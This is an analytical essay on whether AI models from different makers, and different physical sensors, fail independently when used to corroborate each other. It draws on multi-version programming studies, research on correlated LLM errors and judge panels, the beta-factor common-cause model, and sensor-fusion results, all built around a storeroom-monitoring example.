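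Many newer VLMs no longer use CLIP. Of the six that Zhang tested, only the two LLaVA models use it. Idefics3 uses SigLIP, a later encoder that scored 51 out of 135 on the test above, and the three Qwen models have their own encoders, which accept images at varying resolutions. On the questions about CLIP-blind pairs, scored individually so that guessing gets 50%, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 53% and Idefics3-8B scored 51%, so a better encoder alone evidently did not solve the problem. Qwen2.5-VL scored 55% in its 7B version and 75% in its 32B version. Both versions' encoders have the same dimensions and number of layers, so some of what looked like blindness may have been a failure of the language part, which fits the probe results.

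Zhang's rankings also suggest that models can ignore the same items without sharing an encoder. In the test on whether an object is present, the average correlation was 0.59 within families and 0.54 between them.

### Shared training data

Vision models that share no components can still have overlapping training data. Developers use the same collections of images and text from the web and the same sets of hand-labelled photographs. They also train models on captions that a single stronger model, known as a teacher, has written for many images. Each of these sources could spread errors in its own way.

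Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and people tend to leave out the same things. Gideoni and colleagues give an example from COCO, a widely used set of photographs with captions written by people. According to a vision model, two photographs of small birds on branches had almost nothing in common (a similarity of −0.06), but their captions had a similarity of 0.97. Training an encoder to match pictures to captions does little to make it distinguish such pictures. One inference is that this could explain why four encoders trained on different data all had trouble with orientation, since few captions mention which way a dog is facing. Another is that it could affect claims of absence, because hardly anyone captions a photograph of a room with "no one is here".

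Vision models could learn the habits of the people who labelled their training data. If annotators drew boxes only around people in plain view, a detector and a VLM trained on those boxes might both overlook a man half hidden by shelves, even if their designs were entirely different. An overseer who chose the detector because it has no language prior would still have a second source that misses the same people.

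A teacher's captions could have a stronger effect, because a single model's errors would reach every student. Random errors matter less, since a student that learns from many captions can average them out. But if the teacher regularly misses people in poor light, its captions will describe occupied dark rooms as empty, and the students will learn to do the same. Students from five different makers could then agree about the storeroom because they all learned the same mistake from one teacher.

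Gideoni and colleagues found that a VLM can fail to recognize a concept that both its encoder and its language part already represent, if the concept never appeared in the paired images and text used to connect them. Two VLMs connected with the same captions might therefore have the same gaps, even if their encoders and language parts differ. The experiment does not measure how often this happens with the models people use.

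To separate the effects of training data from those of model design, researchers would need to train VLMs of one design on captions from different teachers, and VLMs of different designs on captions from one teacher, then count the errors that each pair of models shares. None of the experiments described here does this. The comparison of MetaCLIP with DFN comes closest, but it covers only encoders. It is reasonable to suspect that teacher-written captions make VLMs fail together, but no experiment here measures this. Makers of closed models seldom publish their training data, so an overseer usually cannot check whether it overlaps.

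### Which claims are most exposed

Almost all of these experiments used still images and asked about one object or part, so we mostly have to infer how the causes of shared mistakes affect claims that cannot be checked by pointing to something.

Language priors probably do the most harm to claims such as "no one entered" and "nothing unusual happened", which are the usual answers for a storeroom. They can also lead models to report that a fire extinguisher is still on the wall after someone has taken it, just as models reported missing parts as present in *CounterCount*. That test named the part to count, so answers to an open question such as "Did anything unusual happen?" may be worse.

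Unused information is a particular danger when the answer depends on a small part of a large input. An intruder might appear in only two of the 21,600 frames sampled from the night. Even if the encoder registers him in both, those two frames have to outweigh 21,598 others that suggest nobody was there. Dividing the video into one-minute clips should help, because each answer then depends on fewer frames. But in Zhang's examples, models denied objects that were present in single images, so short clips will not remove the problem.

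The encoders' weaknesses matter more for totals. To count how many people entered, a model must distinguish people coming in from people going out, and orientation was among the hardest items for all four encoders in the table. Direction may be easier to judge from several frames than from one image. Language priors are less likely to distort totals, since there is no well-known number of times that a storeroom door opens.

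For judgments about mood or picture quality, shared captions are the more likely cause of shared mistakes. Models that learned the word "tense" from the same captions may apply it to the same scenes. Their agreement would then show that they use the word the same way, which is of little use to an overseer who means something else by it.

The effect that Vo and colleagues found in their grids may also occur with patterns over time. After hours of similar footage, a model may report what the surrounding minutes would predict. If a light flickers every ten minutes but misses one flicker, several models could report the missing flicker anyway and agree that the pattern was unbroken.

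## Do models from different makers fail independently?

In the 1980s, software engineers asked a similar question about human programmers. Some proposed making critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote on their outputs. The plan assumed that separately written versions would seldom fail on the same input.

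In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with each other, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each also had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million new cases and compared their output with that of a 28th program they trusted.

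Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than expected, and on some cases eight failed. Even if every program had failed independently on one case in a hundred, a higher rate than any of them had, a case with eight failures would have occurred only about once in 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment.

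Ganssle, the editor of *The Embedded Muse*, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", at least for the problem in their experiment. Some supporters of the voting method objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

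Two earlier experiments could not have detected cases where both programs produced the same wrong output, because they counted any output the programs agreed on as correct. An overseer makes the same assumption when they treat agreement between two models as proof that no one entered the storeroom.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The students' programs failed together even though the students had not copied from each other. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown how separately written programs could fail together.

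Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. For an input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it, and let *p* be the average of *θ* over all inputs. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = average of *θ*(*x*)² = *p*² + variance of *θ*

If two programs each fail on a random input with probability *p*, and they fail independently, both fail with probability *p*². This happens only if every input is equally likely to defeat a program, so that the variance in difficulty is zero. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than *p*², even when their developers have never met.

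The same calculation works for models watching the storeroom. Suppose 10% of the nights with an intruder are hard. On those nights 82% of models miss him, and on the others 2% do. A model chosen at random then misses 10% of intruders. Two models both miss 6.8%, compared with 1% if they failed independently, and three all miss 5.5%, compared with 0.1%.

Voting hardly helps either. A majority vote of three models misses 9.3% of intruders, and a majority vote of five misses 9.6%. As the panel grows, the miss rate approaches 10%, because most models in a large panel are wrong on every hard night. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether adding versions could eventually raise the failure rate, and in this example it does after the third model.

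A different maker could still help if different nights were hard for its models. The variance in the formula would then be replaced by the covariance of two difficulty functions, *θ*₁ for one maker and *θ*₂ for the other. The covariance would be zero if the two makers' hard nights were unrelated, and negative if nights that were hard for one maker's models tended to be easy for the other's.

Improving the models may also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's approach to programs that are being debugged, and examines the trade-off between greater reliability and a possible loss of diversity. Makers who refine their models against the same public tests might face the same trade-off.

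### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The largest comparisons across makers tested language models on text, not on images or recordings. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models, all now old. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

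On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An overseer who paired those two would have had almost no second opinion, even though they came from different companies.

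Sharing a maker increased agreement on errors by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace. On both leaderboards, more accurate models also agreed more on errors, but this effect was larger than the maker's only on Helm. There, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds five points.

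The 60% is how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It doesn't measure the chance that both are wrong at the same time, so it cannot go into the effective-votes formula. For a yes-or-no claim, it would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers all questions and allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often, simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

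CAPA = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

The observed agreement *A* is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. For one question with options *o*, that is the sum of *p*₁(*o*)*p*₂(*o*), and *A* averages this over all questions. For the chance agreement *C*, let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let *k* be the number of options:

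*C* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × average of 1/(*k* − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models pick the correct option, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong one. If two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and put all their probability on one answer, *C* is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models with those accuracies would, and 1 means they always agree.

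Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose as models became more capable. Makers' methods may be converging. Alternatively, strong models may make so few mistakes on easy questions that their remaining errors fall mostly on hard questions with a tempting wrong option, or on questions where the answer key is wrong. CAPA adjusts for each model's average accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between questions, and Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that those differences alone could produce a positive score. Either explanation leaves the overseer with a problem, because the models still err together.

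Shared errors also distort one model's judgment of another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because any wrong answer they shared with it counted as correct. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

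### Nine judges, or thirty-two

Shared wrong answers would matter less if a panel still behaved like several independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far this was true of nine language models from seven families on three text tasks. In two of the tasks, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each task had 1,000 items, and the majority answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct.

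| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (three labels) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (three labels) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (two labels) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those (90.9%), so they agreed on the same wrong label 29 times. On the other 22 items that all nine got wrong, they split between two wrong labels, and that disagreement would at least have warned an overseer of a problem.

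Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli drew equally from items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and many annotators had sometimes rejected the "correct" label. But sorting the items into three levels of human disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, and using ten levels explained 13.5%. Evidently, the items that are hard for models are not always the ones people disagree about.

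Weighting judges by their reliability closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

The best-judge column overstates how well an overseer would do with a single judge, because Kohli identified the best one after seeing the results. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so no single judge was best on both. On MNLI, the panel's accuracy was 4.5 points higher than the average judge's 67.5%. If an overseer has no test results for their own task, a panel can protect them from relying on a poor model, even when agreement among its members is weak evidence.

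Adding judges does little to increase the number of effective votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) reports that 32 models given the same three tasks produced 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli had found with nine models. The paper also compares the panel's mix of labels with the mix that people gave, and finds that the panel's error was about the same as that of 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen human annotators. These figures are slightly higher, but an overseer checking whether one claim is true should use the effective-vote figures.

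Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two models in each. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made their errors more varied, even though the models removed ranked in the top six for accuracy and those added ranked 15th or lower. The gains are small, but they show that a strong model can be redundant if the panel already has others like it.

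Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to detect such redundancy without an answer key. They collected replies from 38 models to open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, as one would zip two files together. If two replies have similar patterns, the pair compresses to little more than the size of one compressed alone. They adjusted the resulting similarity scores for how often each character appeared, then compared them with the models' shared errors on ten unrelated tests.

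Pairs of models whose replies had the least in common shared fewer errors. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. There was almost no such trend when replies were compared by meaning. Using compression to compare replies might help an overseer choose between two candidates for a panel, but even the least similar group shared more errors than chance would produce.

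Numerical answers can also share errors by all being too high or all being too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. On a logarithmic scale, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model cut its error by a median of only 1.7%. Combining answers from five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's own answers, but no combination beat the most accurate model.

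When the models in that study saw each other's estimates and revised their own, the spread of answers shrank by 93%, but their shared error barely changed. An overseer who saw only the final answers would have found near-perfect agreement and not known that most of it came from the discussion.

### Why pairs cannot reveal the all-wrong rate

Most of these results rest on comparing two models at a time, which does not settle the all-wrong rate, as the storeroom example showed.

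Suppose three models each err half the time. In one scenario the number of models that err is always odd, and in another it is always even. The table shows how often each number of errors occurs in each scenario, assuming no model is favoured over the others.

| Models that err | Always odd | Always even | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| One | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Two | 0 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
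| All three | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

In all three columns, any two of the models both err in a quarter of the cases, as independence predicts for models that each err half the time. Their errors are uncorrelated, so the formula counts the three models as three effective votes. But for a yes-or-no claim, the three models agree only when all are right or all are wrong. Their agreement is therefore always wrong in the odd world, where the number of models that err is always odd, and always right in the even world, where that number is always even.

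Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that figures for pairs of models can mislead. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions with open-ended answers, every model was wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%.

Chen used a hidden-score model, like the one from Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu described earlier, to predict from pairwise data alone how often all the models would fail together. When fitted to the average overlap between pairs, it predicted that they would all fail together on 2.1% of the problems. A version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. For randomly chosen panels, the prediction was right for two models but increasingly too low as the panel grew. Chen concludes that pairwise figures do not capture the way some problems make all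 the models fail at once.

This is a single-author preprint. With only 17 events, the 95% interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The other counts are smaller. All 67 models failed on 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, and all 18 models in one group failed on 5 of 63 programming problems.

The format of a question can also change how often all the models are wrong. On 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model was wrong on ten of them, or 12.7%. With 52 models and four options, lucky guesses are enough to make it rare for every model to be wrong. But a panel of five language models graded the open answers, and if they rejected the same correct answers, some of those ten failures would be grading errors.

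### Where agreement did help

Other experiments from 2026 found agreement more useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared three ways to choose among twelve answers that Qwen3-235B had written to the same problem. The first took the most common answer. The second had a single model score the answers. The third had several models from different makers solve the problem separately, and chose the answer that most of them reached.

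On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the third method, agreement between makers, chose the right answer 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those twelve candidates. Taking the most common answer got 36.7%, and scoring got 30.0%. The lead over the most common answer is only six problems, but agreement between makers also came first on the six other tests, usually by smaller margins. It roughly matched the best of four specially trained checking models on mathematics and beat all four on science.

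Liu's panel can succeed where Kohli's did not because wrong answers to a competition problem can scatter. Four models that all fail may give four different numbers, and the overseer then sees disagreement. Liu describes this with a formula in which *s* is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that most attracts the others:

P(all *M* models agree on a wrong answer) = *s*ᴹ × P(all *M* models err)

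If four models all err on the same 5% of problems and *s* is one half, they give the same wrong answer on only 0.3% of problems. In Liu's tests, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer to none of the AIME problems, 3.0% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

Liu attributes the last figure to the limited number of options. But four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only once in 729 times, so something must have led them to it. It may not have been a shared misconception. Where Liu's tests overlap with Chen's, the scores differ by more than the choice of models is likely to explain.

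| Test | Best single model in Chen's study | Consensus of Liu's panel |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.6% | 95.6% |
| GPQA | 84.6% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.0% | 45.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on Chen's MMLU-Pro questions and was also in Liu's pool. The difference between the studies' question samples could hardly cut the score almost in half. A more likely cause is the way the software prompted the models or read their answers. Chen mentions that an earlier grading program misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points.

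The same doubt applies to the 5.2% all-wrong rate. In Liu's test, Qwen3-235B made twelve attempts at each of the 500 MATH-500 problems and solved all but seven at least once. It therefore solved at least ten of the 17 problems that all 67 of Chen's models failed, and ten is also roughly the excess over Chen's prediction. When a grader wrongly rejects correct answers, the models appear to share a failure, so both the 5.2% and the 14.3% may partly measure grading errors. This doesn't affect the mathematical point about pairs.

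A panel also did well in *SynthAVE*, a study at Amazon (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026). Seven models, each given three prompts, served as 21 judges. They decided whether a product's written description supported a stated attribute, such as its color. The majority matched the reference label for 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single judge did better. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which gave the panel about 2.6 effective votes. A panel can therefore outperform its members even with few effective votes.

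The comparison favours the panel, though. A program had labelled each product, and for the 89% of products where the panel's majority agreed with the program, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label without review. Experts decided the labels for the rest. On the accepted products, the majority was therefore always marked right, and any judge who disagreed with it was marked wrong.

An audit of 400 accepted products is better evidence. An expert overturned 12 of the labels, but none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. Zero errors in 100 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The program also supported those 100 labels, so the audit didn't test agreement among judges alone. The task was also fairly easy, since the description often states the answer, as in "Silver Finish".

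Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they compare the panel with different things. Kohli compared it with its best member, and Liu with repeated answers from one model. Chen made both comparisons. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. But when Chen chose models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

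### What carries over to images and recordings

Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is the safest finding to apply to video, because it requires only that some inputs be harder than others. Footage of a dark corner is probably harder for most makers' models than footage of a lit doorway. The measured numbers are harder to apply, since a result of two effective votes on sentences about everyday scenes is weak evidence of how many votes a panel would have on a night of video.

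The number of possible wrong answers affects how often models agree on an error, whatever the kind of input. "No one entered" is a yes-or-no claim, so *s* in Liu's formula is 1 and all models that are wrong give the same answer. If four models all miss the intruder on 5% of the nights when there is one, they unanimously report an empty storeroom on those nights. The near-absence of unanimous errors on competition mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible, therefore does not show that such errors will be rare on yes-or-no claims.

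Agreement on a total is more promising, because models that miscount often give different numbers unless they share an expectation, such as how many legs an animal has. But if two models both tend to miss quick openings of the door, both counts may be too low, as in the estimation study. If they count 31 and 33 openings when the true total is 40, the average is still 8 too low.

The text results apply most directly to the judge that compares a claim with another model's description. Kohli and Li and colleagues studied nearly the same task, so adding more judges at this step should add few independent votes. Money for a ninth judge would probably be better spent on another blind description of the video, if it comes from a model that fails on different footage.

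Choosing a model from a different maker helps in that search, but not much. With three judges, Scarinci and colleagues got 91.8% accuracy from three model families and 89.9% from one family with three prompts. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not detect a difference in shared error between models of the same family and models of different families. In Zhang's image tests, models from different families still tended to ignore the same items, though less than models from one family did. An overseer choosing between two candidates for the storeroom panel would learn more from their mistakes on footage with known intruders than from who made them.

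## Is a different sensor better evidence than a second model?

Any second model the overseer picks processes the same video as the first. If an intruder stayed behind the shelves all night, no frame shows him, so a model can correctly report that the video shows nobody even though he was in the room. The overseer can also give the same model another recording of the storeroom, or check another physical measurement from the same night, such as the log of the door's contact switch.

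| Corroboration | Storeroom example | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model, same recording | A second VLM given the same video | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Anything the camera missed, and mistakes both models make |
| Same model, another recording | Video from a camera in the opposite corner | Hidden areas, a dirty lens, lost frames | The model's language prior and its other weaknesses |
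| Another physical measurement | A door switch or a microphone | Mistakes of the camera or the model, if the event left a trace that the sensor registers | Events without such a trace, and failures of anything the sensors share |

Which of these helps most depends on why the first report was wrong. In the running example, three models all miss the intruder on 5% of the nights when there is one. If the cause is a dark corner, a second camera with a better view should remove most of those misses. If the models miss the intruder because they have all learned that storerooms are usually empty, they may give the same answer about the second camera's video. The switch can help in either case, so the overseer doesn't need to know the cause.

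### What the door switch tests

A switch log with no openings supports the claim that the door did not open. To conclude that no one entered, the overseer has to assume that the switch was working, that the door was shut when the log began and that there is no other way in. Even then, someone who hid in the room before closing time could be there all night. An opening doesn't prove an entry either, since a guard may have looked in and left.

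Suppose 90% of intruders use this door and the switch registers 99% of its openings. The switch then logs nothing on 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9% of nights with an intruder. Suppose it also logs nothing on 95% of nights without one, because a guard opens the door on the other 5%. An empty log then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.109, or about 8.7, in favor of no intruder. That is slightly weaker evidence than the ratio of 9 from a single model.

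The switch is more useful when combined with the models. The three models' agreement has a likelihood ratio of 14.5, and adding a fourth model with the same shared failure would lower it to 13.1. Adding an empty switch log would raise it to about 127 if the switch's misses are unrelated to the models'. An overseer who began with even odds would then be 99.2% confident that no one entered, compared with 94% from the models alone.

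But some of the misses are probably related. Suppose 1% of intruders come in by the second door and stay behind the shelves, where neither the camera nor the switch can detect them. If each source's overall miss rate is unchanged and the other misses are independent, the models and the switch together miss 1.4% of intruders instead of 0.55%, and the ratio falls to about 49. This is still more than three times the ratio for the models alone. Adding more models, or more switches on the first door, could not raise the ratio above 100, because they would all miss that 1%.

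A power cut could also stop both the camera and the switch. If the overseer's software treats a missing entry as a closed door, four hours without power look like four hours without an opening. A switch with its own battery that reports "closed" every minute avoids this problem, because its silence is then a warning. (An intruder might cut the power on purpose, but sources that one party can influence are a separate problem.)

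Sensors can also appear to disagree because their clocks differ. If the switch's clock runs four minutes ahead of the camera's, a door opening logged at 03:12 appears in the video at 03:08. An overseer who watches only the minute around 03:12 will see a closed door and may dismiss a real entry as a false alarm.

When the clocks agree, the log also makes the video easier to check. If the log shows three openings, the overseer can watch three short clips instead of six hours of video, although the clips would miss anyone who came in another way. For the claim that the door opened twelve times, the log provides a separate count that includes any openings missing from the model's list of timestamps.

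### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design fire alarms and emergency shutdown systems have long had to allow for components that fail together. They call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. The usual model splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If each of two sensors fails with a small probability *p* when needed, then

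P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Suppose two switches on the storeroom door each miss 1% of openings. If their failures are independent, both miss an opening with probability 0.01%. If β, the fraction of each switch's failures that are shared, is 15%, the probability is 0.15% from shared failures plus 0.007% from independent ones. The total is about 0.16%, or sixteen times as high. Nearly all of it comes from shared failures, so making the independent failures rarer would hardly help.

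The second switch also does little to help establish whether there is an intruder. It cuts missed door openings from 1% to 0.16%, but the share of intruders that the switches miss falls only from 10.9% to 10.1%, because most of the intruders they miss never used that door.

The three storeroom models have a β of 50%, since half of each model's 10% miss rate comes from the shared failure. In the basic beta-factor model, a common cause disables every component in the group, as the shared failure does here. Real common causes often disable only some of the components, and some engineers use extended versions of the model that allow for this.

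Engineers estimate β from checklists or from records of past failures. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sensors are physically separated and whether different people maintain them. The answers give a β between 1% and 10% for sensors. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues instead reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They counted the dangerous failures that no automatic check had caught and checked which shared a cause.

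| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Suggested β | β in the 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters (level, pressure, temperature, flow) | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

The suggested values are at least double the earlier ones, which were based largely on expert judgment and figures from the nuclear industry. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated them.

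Even with good records, the estimate of β depends on the method. Hauge and colleagues' data on level transmitters include 54 failures, 13 of which belonged to three common-cause events. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. A second method counts each common-cause event as two failures, regardless of its size, and gives 6 / (41 + 6), or 13%. A third, which assumes that the transmitters work in groups of nine, gives 18%. One event accounted for nine of the 13 failures. Without it, the first method would give 9%, so a few years without a large event can make sensors look much more independent than they are.

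These values are for similar components. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, components that engineers group together to analyse common-cause failure usually share a similar purpose, maker, maintenance or surroundings. A camera and a door switch have less in common, so their β for technical faults may well be lower than 15%. But sensors with different designs can still fail together. Hauge and colleagues give the example of one operator who calibrates all the transmitters on a vessel. Similarly, one electrician could wire both storeroom sensors to the same faulty supply. Hauge and colleagues also warn that having many kinds of device at a site gives technicians less practice with each, which can lead to new mistakes.

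When failures are rare, the correlation between them has almost the same effect as β. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) shows that two systems with the same failure probability *p* and an error correlation of ρ fail together with a probability of about ρ*p* + *p*². If each fails once in 10,000 cases, independent systems would fail together once in 100 million. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to about once in a million. In the paper's tests on simple classification problems, the correlations between neural networks were at least 0.1.

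### Cameras, lidar and radar

Researchers have tested different sensors on the same scene most thoroughly in cars. Many automated vehicles combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Radar works in the dark and works well in bad weather, but its echoes can bounce off nearby structures and make it detect objects that aren't there.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, compared combinations of these sensors on 58 driving sequences in weather ranging from clear to heavy snow. They scored each system from 0 to 100 on how well it located cars in a view from above, penalising both missed cars and false detections. Adding lidar to one system with a camera and radar raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding a camera to a system that already had lidar and radar raised the score only from 77.5 to 78.6. Their own method, RAF, gives less weight to the parts of the camera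 image that it estimates are unreliable, and it scored 82.0.

The results look different when the sequences are sorted by how much snow, rain or fog obscured the camera's view.

| System | Clear view | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| The same, with a camera simply added | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| The same, with a camera added by RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

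The system in the first row doesn't use the camera, but its score is 18 points lower on the sequences where the camera's view was fully obscured. Another lidar and radar system dropped by 30 points. Both drops probably occurred because bad weather also weakens the signals that return to the lidar and radar. Differences between the roads may account for some of the drop, since only nine sequences had a fully obscured view. The first system scored higher in fog (89.7) than in normal weather (76.8), and the fog itself is unlikely to be the reason.

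In the second row, an obscured camera makes the result worse than no camera. An overseer makes a similar mistake by counting "no person visible" from a camera with a dirty lens as evidence that nobody is there. They should first ask whether the camera would have shown a person if one were there. RAF improves results by estimating something similar for each part of the image.

Some of these gains may not carry over to new conditions. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many tests use the same types of weather for training and evaluation. The scores also measure how well the combined system finds cars. They don't show how often all the sensors miss the same car, which matters more to an overseer.

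Different types of sensors can also fail together for reasons other than bad weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known faults of cameras, lidar and radar by origin. Several can affect all three sensors: timing errors, mounts shifted by vibration, lost data packets, and software crashes that stop the data without warning. Using a sensor that relies on a different physical signal doesn't protect against these faults.

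Possenti and colleagues also note that systems which combine sensors can hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. This may be acceptable for a car that must keep driving. The storeroom overseer needs each sensor's separate report, because a combined verdict of "no entry" would hide that the switch had registered an opening.

Sensors with overlapping views provide redundancy but not independence, according to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020). The paper proposes separate sensing channels, so that a car can continue safely on one if the other is unavailable. By that standard, a VLM and a person detector that use the same camera are one channel, and a switch with its own battery and log is another.

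### Does the model use the sound?

Many cameras already have a microphone, which can pick up footsteps behind the shelves. But if one model receives both the picture and the sound, it may base its description of the sound mostly on the picture.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, tested this by changing the soundtracks of short videos. They asked models to describe what they saw and heard in 250 clips with their original sound and 250 with sound from an unrelated clip. A language model then scored how well each description matched what people had written about the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open-weight model, scored 60% on the original clips and 23% on the altered ones. In one altered clip, a helicopter flew over a city while the soundtrack had a crying baby and a child speaking. The model mentioned the child but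 also described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct".

The model's internal numbers for the audio captured much of the real sound. When the researchers translated them into words, those words scored 61% on the altered clips. Two other open-weight models also scored higher internally than in their descriptions: MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75% internally and 22% in its descriptions, and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 60% and 34%. When the researchers stopped Qwen2.5-Omni's later layers from using the picture, its descriptions of the sound improved almost to the level of the original clips. On the original clips, cutting off the sound lowered the score by only about 10%, so the model could guess most of the sounds without the audio.

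Another comparison used Qwen2.5-VL, the model that Qwen2.5-Omni was built from, which received the picture but no sound. For 85% of the words that Qwen2.5-Omni used for sounds, Qwen2.5-VL had the same word among its three most likely choices. This figure probably overstates the picture's influence, because Qwen2.5-VL also received the description up to that point. After "the sound of a helicopter", the word "flying" is easy to guess even without a picture.

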